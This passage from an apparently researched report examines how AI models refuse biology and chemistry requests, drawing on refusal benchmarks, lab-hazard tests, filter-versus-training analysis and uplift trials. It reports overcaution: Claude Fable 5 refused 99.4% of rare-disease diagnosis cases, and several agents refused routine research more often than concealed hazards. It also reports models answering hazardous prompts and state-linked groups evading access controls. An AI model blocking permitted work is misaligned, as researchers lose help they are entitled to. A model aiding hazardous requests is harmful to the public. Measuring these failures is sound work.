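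The choice of test can matter even more than the choice of J. Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of the dual-use requests in RefusalBench, but in June it refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the benign requests in RefusalBench and 21% of the harmless prompts in BioTIER. RefusalBench's narrower subject probably explains part of the difference for Claude, which also refused some harmless protein engineering prompts in BioTIER. The narrower subject can't easily explain the difference for Kimi K2.6, which neither paper discusses. The company hosting Kimi K2.6 may have added its own filter, or the two sets of graders may have treated the model's replies differently.

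The general instructions given to a model can change how often it refuses. Weidener and colleagues repeated part of their test on five models with four other instructions, one of which told the model to refuse when in doubt. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by less than 7 percentage points across the four instructions. The other three models' rates varied by 27 to 87 points, mainly because the cautious instruction made them refuse more.

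### Answers that hold something back

A model can also give only part of what the user wanted. Weidener and colleagues graded replies on a five-category scale: full answers, partial answers, evasions, direct refusals and replies with no usable content. A partial answer addresses the task but leaves out something substantial and adds caveats.

Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but partially answered at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers most often, to 64% of requests, and answered another 16% in full. A simple refusal rate groups these models with ones that answer nearly everything in full.

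These partial answers may not reflect caution. Graders found a safety-related reason in only 32% of them, so many of the rest may have just been incomplete. No one assessed how much the partial answers gave away. According to Weidener and colleagues, they could range from giving a complete procedure with a disclaimer to suggesting something harmless.

The BioTIER benchmark counts a reply that gives only general information as a refusal, while RefusalBench leaves partial answers out of its refusal rate. A model trained to give safe but limited replies, which is the aim of OpenAI's safe-completion method, could therefore look cautious on BioTIER and permissive on RefusalBench.

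### Open-weight and closed models

In BioTIER, no open-weight model refused hazardous prompts nearly as often as the strictest closed models. The strictest open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%. SecureBio argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if people can download a permissive model of similar ability, and in July it estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones in ability. BioTIER's results illustrate the problem, since the most permissive model alone answered 95% of the hazardous prompts, and combining it with five others raised the share only to 97.5%.

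However, several older or smaller closed models refused fewer hazardous prompts than the open-weight GPT-oss 120B. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% of them, while Anthropic's larger models from the same generation refused just over 90%. Marshall and colleagues explain that the company concentrates its strongest protections on its most capable models. Newer generations also refuse more often. The refusal rates of Google's Gemini models rose from about 9–12% to 45–54% in one generation.

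Tests of closed models include any filters around them, so the comparison with open-weight models isn't quite equal. When Marshall and colleagues first tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its replies showed no sign of an outside block, and it refused 45.5% of the hazardous prompts, about as many as GPT-oss 120B. Safety training may therefore have taught the best open-weight model nearly as much as it has taught some closed models.

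RefusalBench also suggests that refusal rates depend heavily on which company provides the model and on any safeguards it adds around the model. After adjusting for the task and the target, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 78). The interval is wide because the comparison includes only four Anthropic models. Weidener and colleagues found no clear difference between American and Asian models, but they tested too few models to rule one out.

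For ordinary research, open-weight models can have the advantage. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked two versions of Claude Opus and four leading open-weight models a question about preparing clinical samples for DNA sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and all the others answered. A molecular biologist gave the best open-weight answers 85% and Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. The test used only one question and one grader, but it shows that a model can refuse to give a researcher help that is available elsewhere.

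### Refusals can change within weeks

Marshall and colleagues repeated BioTIER on four models on 2 July 2026, five to seven weeks after the first tests, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused in May | In July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |

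With 398 prompts and ten runs of each, shifts of 12 points or more are too large to be random variation. The shifts were spread across many hazardous themes, while the share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about 2 points. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in July came from blocks outside the model, so Google had evidently added or tightened a filter. The result also shows that greater caution needn't make a product less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's J on BioTIER rose from about 0.45 to a little over 0.7, close to the 0.73 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refuses far more of both kinds of prompt.

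SecureBio has since begun running BioTIER regularly and publishing the results. Claude Opus 5.5, which refused the question about clinical samples, is the model from the first section that went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts on 29 October to about 57% on 5 November. It refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts on both dates. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later, while it answered 97–99% of the harmless ones. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks outside the models. Results for most of the other models it tracks remained steady.

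Claude Opus 5.5's J improved from about 0.36 to 0.56, and Grok 4.7's fell from about 0.86 to 0.79. Grok 4.7 still has the higher J, but it answers about a fifth of the hazardous prompts, while Claude Opus 5.5 answers about one in a hundred. Someone mainly worried about a catastrophe could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 5.5 despite its lower J.

SecureBio also uses BioTIER to test models before release. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. Scores like these can go out of date within weeks of release, and even if the overall refusal rate stays the same, the model could still answer almost every high-risk prompt on one theme.

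## Do models notice a danger that the request does not name?

The requests in BioTIER and RefusalBench name whatever might be dangerous. But people in laboratories often don't mention a danger, either because they haven't noticed it or because they are hiding it. To respond well, a model then has to identify the danger itself.

### Accidents and misuse call for different replies

A student who asks how long to heat a flask may not mention that it is sealed and could burst. The student would welcome a warning, and it would harm nobody. But if someone plans to cause harm, a detailed explanation of the danger might help them, so the model may have to decline without saying much.

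This difference makes accidents useful for studying hazard awareness. Safety training and filters are unlikely to make a model refuse a question about a hot flask, so if the model gives no warning, it probably didn't notice the danger or didn't treat it as worth mentioning. Information about accidents is also easier to find than information about misuse, because regulations, training manuals and chemical safety sheets contain so much of it. A model that overlooks accident hazards will therefore probably overlook hidden misuse too, but one that notices accident hazards may still miss misuse.

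### What models overlook in the laboratory

LabSafety Bench, which first appeared in October 2024 and was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, tests awareness of ordinary accidents. It has 765 multiple-choice questions that follow US workplace safety rules, and 404 laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended questions. In the scenarios, a model has to identify the hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action. No model scored above 70% on identifying the hazards.

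Newer models still do poorly on a related test. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight recent models photographs, instrument readings and notes from real experiments in chemistry and materials science, and asked what was happening or what to do next. On the safety questions, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 46.9%, and a typical model scored about 30%. GPT-5.5's lead is weak evidence that it is better, because there were only about 20 safety questions, judging from the reported averages, and GPT-5.5 was one of the two models that graded the answers.

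A score below 50% on this test is also less alarming than it sounds. On 100 organic chemistry questions of all kinds, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, compared with 31.0% for a group of undergraduates and 45.9% for a group with PhD-level training.

Experts sorted the errors of the three strongest models. In 40% of the errors, the model had misread or overlooked the evidence, and in another 36%, its explanation or advice didn't fit the situation. Only 7% came from applying a common laboratory rule to a case that called for something else, which is the kind of error to expect from a model that has learned general practice but not the exceptions of a specialised field.

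*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models as planners for a laboratory robot. Each of the 164 tasks combined an instruction with images from the robot's four cameras at a workbench, a sink or a fume hood. The model had to list what was unsafe, judge how serious the risk was and plan the robot's actions. GPT-5.2 had the best overall safety score, 53.7 out of 100, and a typical model scored about 40. People with training in the field scored 87.3. The score averages several measures, including how closely a model's list of hazards matches the experts' list, so it isn't the percentage of tasks in which a model acted safely.

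The gap between models and people was much smaller on multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of scene. The best model answered 78.5% correctly, compared with 92% for people. Multiple-choice questions give away what to look for, and working that out is much of the difficulty when nobody has mentioned a danger.

Sun and colleagues also report results for two models when the danger was in the scene, such as broken glass or an open container, and when it was in the instruction itself.

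| Where the danger lay | Correct response | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the scene | Stop and alert someone | 42.9% | 53.6% |
| In the instruction | Refuse | 88.1% | 83.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 28 tasks of the first kind and 42 of the second, so the differences of 30 and 45 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Both models are old, and the correct action differs between the two rows. For example, a model that noticed broken glass and decided to proceed slowly would be marked wrong in the first row. The comparison is still directly relevant to dangers that a request doesn't name, and both models handled those much worse.

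Models miss hazards partly because they have trouble interpreting images. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) turned scenarios from LabSafety Bench into 1,207 computer-generated pictures. They tested seven models with the pictures alone and with a written list of the objects, their condition and their arrangement. The models detected hazards much better from the written list.

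In one extreme case, a model with 7 billion parameters had an F₁ score of 0 from the pictures and 0.72 from the list. F₁ combines the share of hazardous scenes that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The list included properties such as "flammable", and the score fell to 0.54 when the researchers removed them. The list therefore helped partly by describing the scene and partly by pointing out what was dangerous in it. A model that flagged every scene as hazardous could also get a fair F₁, so the changes in score are more informative than the scores.

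Chakraborty and colleagues then trained two open-weight models to describe a scene in this structured way before judging it. This nearly doubled the models' F₁ when they were given only pictures. The training also rewarded correct verdicts, so the models may have learned something about hazards as well as how to describe scenes.

### Are rare hazards harder to notice?

These results don't show that models miss rare hazards more often than common ones, because the researchers didn't measure how rare each hazard was. Many of the failures involve everyday things. In LABSHIELD, models tended to overlook transparent glassware. Warning symbols are among the first things a laboratory worker learns, but GPT-4o correctly answered only 57% of the questions about recognising symbols, compared with about 86% of those about cause and effect. Claude 4 Sonnet had a similar gap.

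A chemistry study hints at how models handle rare hazards. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) found that models able to tell well-known controlled substances from harmless ones may still do poorly with unfamiliar relatives of the controlled ones. They suggest that such models may have memorised which substances are dangerous without understanding why. But the test measures refusals, so a model could also have recognised an unfamiliar substance and judged it less serious.

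### Hazards inside biology tasks

To test whether a model notices misuse, researchers have to write tasks in which the danger is hard to see. For BioSecBench-Refusal, Wintermute and colleagues had 14 experts write 61 routine tasks, each adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that resemble real research but conceal a hazard. The routine tasks often contain words that sound dangerous, while the experts kept obvious warning words out of the fictional ones.

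The researchers ran every task three times on 16 configurations, which cover ten models from four companies. Each configuration pairs a model with software that lets it use tools and work through a task in several steps.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, so its J, the measure from the previous section, would be negative. However, Wintermute and colleagues don't treat every refusal of a routine task as a mistake. Some of this work is dual-use, and a developer may choose to be stricter than the journals that published it.

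That strictness hinders researchers who use the models. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, a co-author of the benchmark, on using leading models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle's organisation and LatchBio, which developed the benchmark together, both work on AI for biology and have an interest in fewer refusals. A small independent result supports the complaint. In one run of *LABBench2*, a test of biology research skills, GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of 14 questions on DNA cloning, an everyday laboratory technique, on biosecurity grounds.

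### What a correlation of 0.91 can show

Across the 16 configurations, those that refused more of the dangerous tasks also tended to refuse more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the surface wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. A model with enough skill in biology to work out a concealed hazard could refuse many of the dangerous tasks and few of the routine ones. The two rates would rise together if the configurations all reacted to technical language and differed mainly in how sensitive they were to it.

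The correlation doesn't establish this by itself. Let R be the share of routine tasks that a configuration refuses, and H the share of tasks with concealed hazards that it refuses. The correlation between R and H is exactly 1 if H = R − 0.1 for every configuration, so that they all refuse routine work more often than dangerous work, and also if H = R + 0.3, so that they all refuse dangerous work far more often. A high correlation shows only that the configurations differ mainly in overall strictness, which would also be true of excellent hazard detectors set to different levels of caution.

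The direction of the gap is better evidence, because nearly all the configurations refused the concealed hazards less often, whereas a system that responded to the danger itself would refuse them more often. The experts had written the tasks so that alarming language mostly appeared in the less dangerous ones, and refusals tracked the language. The gap also widened as the biosafety level of the work, a measure of how much containment it needs, rose from 1 to 3.

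Still, the systems might be responding to the subject of a task more than to its vocabulary. A developer who has decided to block most work on dangerous pathogens will also block routine studies of them, even when the user describes them blandly. The false refusals that Campbell and colleagues analysed depended more on overall meaning than on sensitive terms. Matched tasks that change only the wording or only the subject would help to separate the two effects.

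The 16 configurations also provide less evidence than 16 independent ones would. Half use Anthropic models, and configurations from the same company probably share a filter. Anthropic's Opus models were also the strictest on both sets of tasks, and one very strict company can produce a high correlation even if the correlation among the rest is weak.

### Judging a task instead of doing it

In a second condition, the models assessed the tasks without carrying them out. They were told that a task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern. They then had to accept or refuse it and choose their reasons from a fixed list. For a concealed hazard, a refusal counted as correct only if at least one reason matched those of a human reviewer. This comes closer to testing whether a model notices the hazard, because it gets no credit for refusing for the wrong reasons.

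GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the tasks with concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they were supposed to do the tasks. Each configuration makes 138 attempts, three at each of the 46 tasks, so these percentages correspond to 20–27 correct refusals instead of 18. A model often responds the same way each time it receives a task, so as few as three tasks could account for even the largest gain.

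GPT-5.5 also refused much more legitimate work in the judging condition. When it was supposed to do the routine tasks, a filter blocked 40% of them and the model itself refused 4%. In one configuration of the judging condition, the filter again blocked 40%, but the model refused another 20%. The model's refusals therefore rose from about one in 15 to one in three of the routine tasks that got past the filter.

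Prompting GPT-5.5 to look for danger seems to have made it more wary without making it much better at finding hazards. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, though, because only the judging condition required its refusals of concealed hazards to match a reviewer's reasons.

Although the models only had to assess the risk, filters blocked so many requests that there are few results. Wintermute and colleagues therefore call the apparent benefit of reasoning preliminary and say that confirming it would take a larger set of unblocked runs.

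### Does a refusal reflect a sense of the hazard?

A model may refuse a request because of something other than the hazard. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) compares models' replies with their internal activity to test whether a refusal reflects an internal representation of danger.

The study is too preliminary to answer the question. DeLeeuw worked alone, built the method over one weekend and examined the internal activity of only two small models. The method needs calibration to link internal activity to types of reply, and calibrating it on differently framed prompts reversed its ranking of harmless and hazardous prompts. Many of the internal features it relies on also seem to respond to general technical vocabulary, so the method may share the weakness it is meant to detect.

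Aziz and colleagues' work on languages is firmer evidence that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. But the requests they tested were openly harmful, so the work doesn't show whether models detect a danger that the request does not name.

### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge or a filter?

A filter that acts first can explain why a system refuses, but not why it misses a hazard. If a filter blocks a share f of requests and the model declines a share m of the rest, then

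refusal rate = f + (1 − f) × m

For GPT-5.5 on the routine tasks, the total refusal rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.067 ≈ 0.44, so the filter caused about ten of every eleven refusals. We can't tell from those refusals what the model noticed. When the filter lets a dangerous task through and the model carries it out, the model either didn't notice the hazard or didn't act on it.

For laboratory accidents, the evidence mostly suggests that models have relevant knowledge but don't apply it. They do fairly well when a question directs them to the hazard or when someone describes the scene in words, and much worse when they have to pick out the hazard themselves. In a related finding by Bugaud, models could explain a harm when asked about it but still helped to cause it.

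We can't yet say the same about concealed hazards in biology. To notice one, a model has to work out what the task involves and know that this is dangerous. Wintermute and colleagues didn't test these steps separately, so a missed hazard could result from poor analysis, missing knowledge or a failure to check. Asking the models to explain each hazard would help to distinguish these causes.

If models had the knowledge but did not use it, telling them to look for danger should have helped a good deal. The gain in the judging condition was small, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because filters stopped so many of the attempts before the models could assess them.

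## How much of the refusing is done by safety training, and how much by separate filters?

The division varies from product to product. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026), which introduced the BioSecBench-Refusal benchmark, reports that most refusals came from providers' filters before the model had begun to reason. But when LatchBio ran the benchmark on a recent version of Grok 4.6, the refusals came mainly from the model itself, which did better than any other model LatchBio had tested. Two products can refuse equally often, one because of its filter and the other because of its model, but only the second would stay cautious without a filter.

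### How testers tell the layers apart

The easiest evidence to get is in the response a provider sends to a customer's software. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the response arrives as usual, but its stop code, which records why the reply ended, is "refusal". If the block came before the model wrote anything, the reply is empty. When the model itself declines, it writes a refusal in words, and the reply ends with an ordinary stop code.

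A classifier can also stop a reply partway through. A tester can learn more about the model from these blocks, because the unfinished text shows that the model had started to answer. Anthropic advises software developers to discard such text, which makes sense for a product, but a tester who did so would lose evidence.

Testers can misread stop codes. If a customer has set up a fallback, a blocked request goes to a second model, which returns a normal answer. The response names the model that wrote it, but someone who reads only the text would conclude that the first model had complied. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, so a block during a long task may be unrelated to the question being tested.

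A stop code doesn't show what the model would have done without the filter. To learn that, testers need a version with the classifiers off, which only the developer can supply for a closed model. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 this way in April 2026. It has also tested what it calls "railfree" versions, which show what a model is able to do because they have neither filters nor trained refusals.

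Let T be the share of requests that the finished product refuses, and M the share that the model refuses with the classifiers off. If the classifiers only ever add refusals, then

share stopped by the filter alone = T − M

This is an estimate, because the layers can interact. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Testing without those flags could therefore give a lower M than some users would encounter.

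### A gap that users would not have seen

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how large the difference between T and M can be. SecureBio gave several versions of the model the same high-risk task, which takes many steps and requires tools.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Early version, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, classifiers off | 100% |
| Three versions with production safeguards | 100% |
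| Version with neither classifiers nor trained refusals | 0% |

In tests before release with their classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this task. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none, so the filter alone was stopping 97.9% of the requests. With no safeguards, it scored only three points lower on the task than GPT-6 Astra, so its ability had hardly changed. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can stop refusing a task while keeping the ability to do it.

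The repair was quick. SecureBio got access on 26 October, reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Trained refusals can therefore fail on one narrow kind of request, and a developer that knows about the failure can restore them within weeks. But the perfect score covers only the task that revealed the problem, so it doesn't show that the model would refuse related requests equally well.

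Users would not have noticed the failure, since every version with production safeguards refused every request in the assessment. SecureBio still considers the model's own refusals important, because someone might defeat the classifiers, and developers may switch them off for trusted customers.

To illustrate the effect of the second layer with invented figures, suppose a filter misses 1% of hazardous requests. If the model behind it refuses 95% of those that get through, the product answers 0.05% of hazardous requests. If the model refuses only 2.1%, the product answers 0.98%, about 20 times as many. However, this assumes the two layers miss different things. If a developer trains both on the same list of dangers, a topic missing from the list could get past both.

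### Almost every rare-disease case refused

The clearest case of too much refusal is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) compared it with two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight sets of medical and biological questions. They scored answers against fixed keys and counted refusals separately from mistakes.

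In one test set, RareBench, models are given the signs recorded for patients with rare diseases and must name the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases (99.4%). The other three models refused none and ranked the correct disease first in 21–28% of cases. All of Fable 5's refusals came with the "refusal" stop code and an empty reply, so the block came before any answer.

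| Question set | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease diagnosis (RareBench) | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| Findings of biomedical papers | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Specialist medical exams, text | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Specialist medical exams, with images | 400 | 8.0% |
| Radiology images (two sets) | 429 | 0% |

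Counting refusals as errors would have understated Fable 5's knowledge. On the licensing exam, its accuracy was 79.7% with refusals counted as errors and 96.6% on the questions it answered, while the other models scored 94–96%. Fable 5 earned no credit on 258 questions, including 215 that all three other models answered correctly.

On the text version of the specialist exams, 39 of the 305 blocked responses contained substantial clinical reasoning. In those cases the model evidently did not refuse, and something outside it stopped the reply. The empty responses to the rare-disease cases don't show what blocked them, but safety training alone is unlikely to have produced a refusal rate of 99.4%, because both earlier Claude models answered these cases.

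### Five explanations for the rare-disease refusals

Okonkwo and colleagues tested five possible causes: references to death in the list of signs, the wording of the prompt, the length of the list, the disease group, and whether a case dealt with biological mechanisms or a patient's symptoms. They concluded that only the disease group explained much.

Rewording the prompt made little difference to how often Fable 5 refused. The original prompt described the model as a support system for a specialist doctor. When the researchers resubmitted the 1,115 refused cases in plainer words, the model still refused 1,011 of them. It ranked the right disease first in 39% of the 104 cases it now answered, but those cases may have been easier than the rest.

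Refusal rates varied widely between RareBench's four collections of cases. The rate was 99.7% in a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, about 85% in two others, and 48.8% in one whose answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases of adults. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they correspond to 1,011 refusals among 1,115 cases, which matches the second run. With the original prompt, Fable 5 refused nearly everything in every collection, so the disease group helps predict which cases it answered in the second run but doesn't explain the refusals in the first.

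The near-total refusal also weakens the tests that seemed to rule out other causes, because with only seven cases not refused, there was hardly any variation to explain. All seven were among the 501 cases without references to death, which would happen by chance only about once in 280 times. Okonkwo and colleagues nevertheless dismiss such references as a cause, because the model refused 98.6% of the cases without them and 100% of the 621 cases with them. Most of the metabolic cases also carried codes for death in infancy or childhood, so the effects of disease group and references to death are hard to separate. The test of list length was weaker still, since it compared 23 refused cases with two answered ones.

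Even within a collection, the model could answer one case of a disease and refuse another. It answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused the third. The model got each question only once with each prompt, so some of these differences could be random.

On the licensing exam, 92% of the refusals were for questions from the first stage, which covers basic science. Based on the reported shares, Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the more clinical ones. The rare-disease refusals may have a similar cause. Metabolic disorders often show up as abnormal levels of chemicals in blood or urine, and a filter may classify a list of such signs as biochemistry. But this is a guess, and Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't find one explanation that fitted all the question sets.

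The rarity of the diseases doesn't seem to be the main cause either. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from around the time of the launch, tried 120 exam questions on Fable 5. The model's safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With so few questions, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. But few scientific subjects have more public text than high-school biology, so a shortage of text can't explain why the safeguards blocked those questions.

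### Anthropic's account

Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier had caused the refusals. They reasoned that either the classifier was operating far outside its stated purpose or Anthropic had a safeguard it had never described. Anthropic had also promised to pass blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, but all 1,945 blocked responses in their study listed Fable 5 as the model.

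Anthropic's pages explain most of this. The researchers took the classifier's scope from an example about designing viruses, but Anthropic also warned in its launch announcement that "most requests related to biology and chemistry" would go to Opus 4.8. The announcement's figure of under 5% of sessions affected is an average over all uses of the model, including programming, so it doesn't conflict with a much higher rate in medicine. Switching is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but customers who connect their own software have to turn it on, which explains the missing handover.

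The classifier is therefore the most likely cause, but Anthropic's account doesn't explain the pattern. Anthropic wrote in August that it had blocked "almost all biology queries", yet Fable 5 answered more than four-fifths of the licensing exam while answering almost none of the rare-disease cases.

Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier in August, after the study. It had given the original classifier a wide safety margin, which also blocked requests that were very likely harmless. The new rules describe harmless uses in detail, and the company expected the change to help most with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. If the 85% reduction applied evenly, the refusal rate for rare-disease cases would fall to about 15%. But the reduction is an average across Anthropic's products, so refusals in one small field could remain common.

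Later versions have kept the restrictions on research. With Fable 5.1, questions about life sciences research and development still went to an Opus model, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November that Fable 5.2 would also have strong biology safeguards, and that biomedical organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different restrictions. Anthropic still advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research or drug development.

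### What false alarms cost researchers

A block can interrupt a researcher's long project as well as a single question. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that when several AI agents work together, one blocked request can halt the whole session. Blocks are also hard to predict. The researcher behind bede.im describes a week in which Claude Opus refused basic questions about DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. He advises colleagues in affected fields to keep a second model ready.

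How much a block harms users depends partly on what happens next. Someone using Anthropic's app in June would have got an answer from Opus 4.8, which ranked the correct rare disease first in 27% of cases, about as often as GPT-5. A hospital whose own software had no fallback would have got an empty reply. Customers may also have to pay for such replies, because Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output. In the bede.im test, the refusal cost half as much as a complete answer from one of the open-weight models.

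Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to defeat its safeguards, and because biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives. But its August post defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope, and that scope includes legitimate dual-use research. A block on an honest scientist's question about drug design may therefore not count as a false positive. The false positive rate could be low even if many biologists find the model unusable for their work.

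### The case for accepting false alarms

Developers argue that the two kinds of error differ enormously in cost. Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, H the expected harm from answering a malicious request, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × c, or H ÷ c > (1 − p) ÷ p

If one request in a thousand is malicious, blocking all thousand is worthwhile when answering the malicious one would do more than 999 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. That is easy to believe when the malicious request is for help with a biological weapon. A fallback strengthens the argument because legitimate users still get an answer, so a false alarm does less harm.

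By the same formula, the case for blocking rare-disease diagnosis is weak. If one such request in ten million came from someone with harmful aims, the ratio would have to be about ten million to justify blocking, and a diagnosis would probably give that person little help. Anthropic's defence is that it had a crude filter ready and waiting for a better one would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, so it wasn't choosing topic by topic.

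Some evidence also suggests that the threat is real. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company concluded that state-linked groups were doing extensive dual-use research and routinely evading its access controls, though it did not take the attempts as a sign of imminent danger from Claude. It also concluded that it would need information about accounts and institutions to verify which users are legitimate. These findings support caution, but they also suggest that a filter that reads only the request will keep blocking honest researchers.

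### What a finished product's refusal rate says about safety training

A finished product's answers are better evidence about its safety training than its refusals are. If it fully answers a hazardous request, both the filter and the model's trained refusals failed on that request, unless a fallback model wrote the answer. A refusal may come from the filter, so it doesn't show whether the model alone would have refused or answered in full.

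Nearly every model in BioTIER answers prompts on one theme within biology, which is therefore good evidence of a gap in safety training. The high refusal rates on other themes are much weaker evidence that safety training works, at least for products with filters. Filters also explain the jump in Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on BioTIER, and perhaps much of the caution of Anthropic's models in RefusalBench, so neither is good evidence about training.

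Stop codes narrow the uncertainty by separating requests a filter blocked from those the model declined, but they don't show how the model would have handled the blocked requests. If a filter blocks a share f of all requests before the model can respond, and the model declines a share d of all requests, then with the filter off the model would refuse between d and d + f. For GPT-5.5 on the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, d was about 4% and f about 40%, so the model's training alone could lead it to refuse between about 4% and 44% of the tasks. For the production versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on SecureBio's high-risk task, the range would be 0% to 100%. The model's actual refusal rate without the filter was near 0% in October and 100% in November, while the product's refusal rate was 100% both times.

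Testers can avoid this problem by running open-weight models without filters. These models are the best public source of evidence on whether trained refusals weaken in fields with little training data. But their developers may have trained them on different safety examples from those used for the leading closed models, so weaker refusals in open-weight models don't establish that closed models have the same weakness.

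## Do gaps in refusal give people real help with dangerous work?

A gap in refusals adds to the danger only if the answers help someone do something they couldn't have done otherwise. Refusal benchmarks can't measure this because they end with the model's reply. Uplift studies measure it by giving some people AI models and others only ordinary resources such as the internet, then comparing their results on the same tasks.

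### Why the comparison group matters

Suppose that 17% of people with a model complete a task. If 16% of people manage it with the internet alone, the model hardly matters, but if only 5% do, it makes a large difference. With p₁ as the success rate with a model and p₀ as the rate without one, researchers usually report one of three measures:

difference = p₁ − p₀

risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

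A rise from 5% to 17% is a difference of 12 percentage points, a risk ratio of 3.4 and an odds ratio of about 3.9. The two ratios are close when success is rare and diverge as it becomes more common. For example, a rise from 40% to 80% doubles the success rate but multiplies the odds by six.

Whether a model's answer counts as help also depends on what it is compared with. If a model answers a hazardous question with a paragraph that anyone could find in a textbook, a refusal benchmark records a failure. But the answer gives close to zero uplift over the internet, and would give little over a capable open-weight model that people can already download.

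To measure what a gap in refusals adds, researchers would need three groups: one with the internet alone, one with a fully safeguarded model, and one with the same model without its safeguards. The difference between the last two groups would show how much help the safeguards prevent. The two largest public studies each have only two groups, so they show how much models can help people but not how much of that help better refusals would have stopped.

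### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked on five tasks that together model a dual-use procedure in virology. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

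Participants received safety training but weren't taught the techniques. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions for reaching it, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group the samples came from.

The main outcome, registered before the trial, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

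The result is so uncertain because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2).

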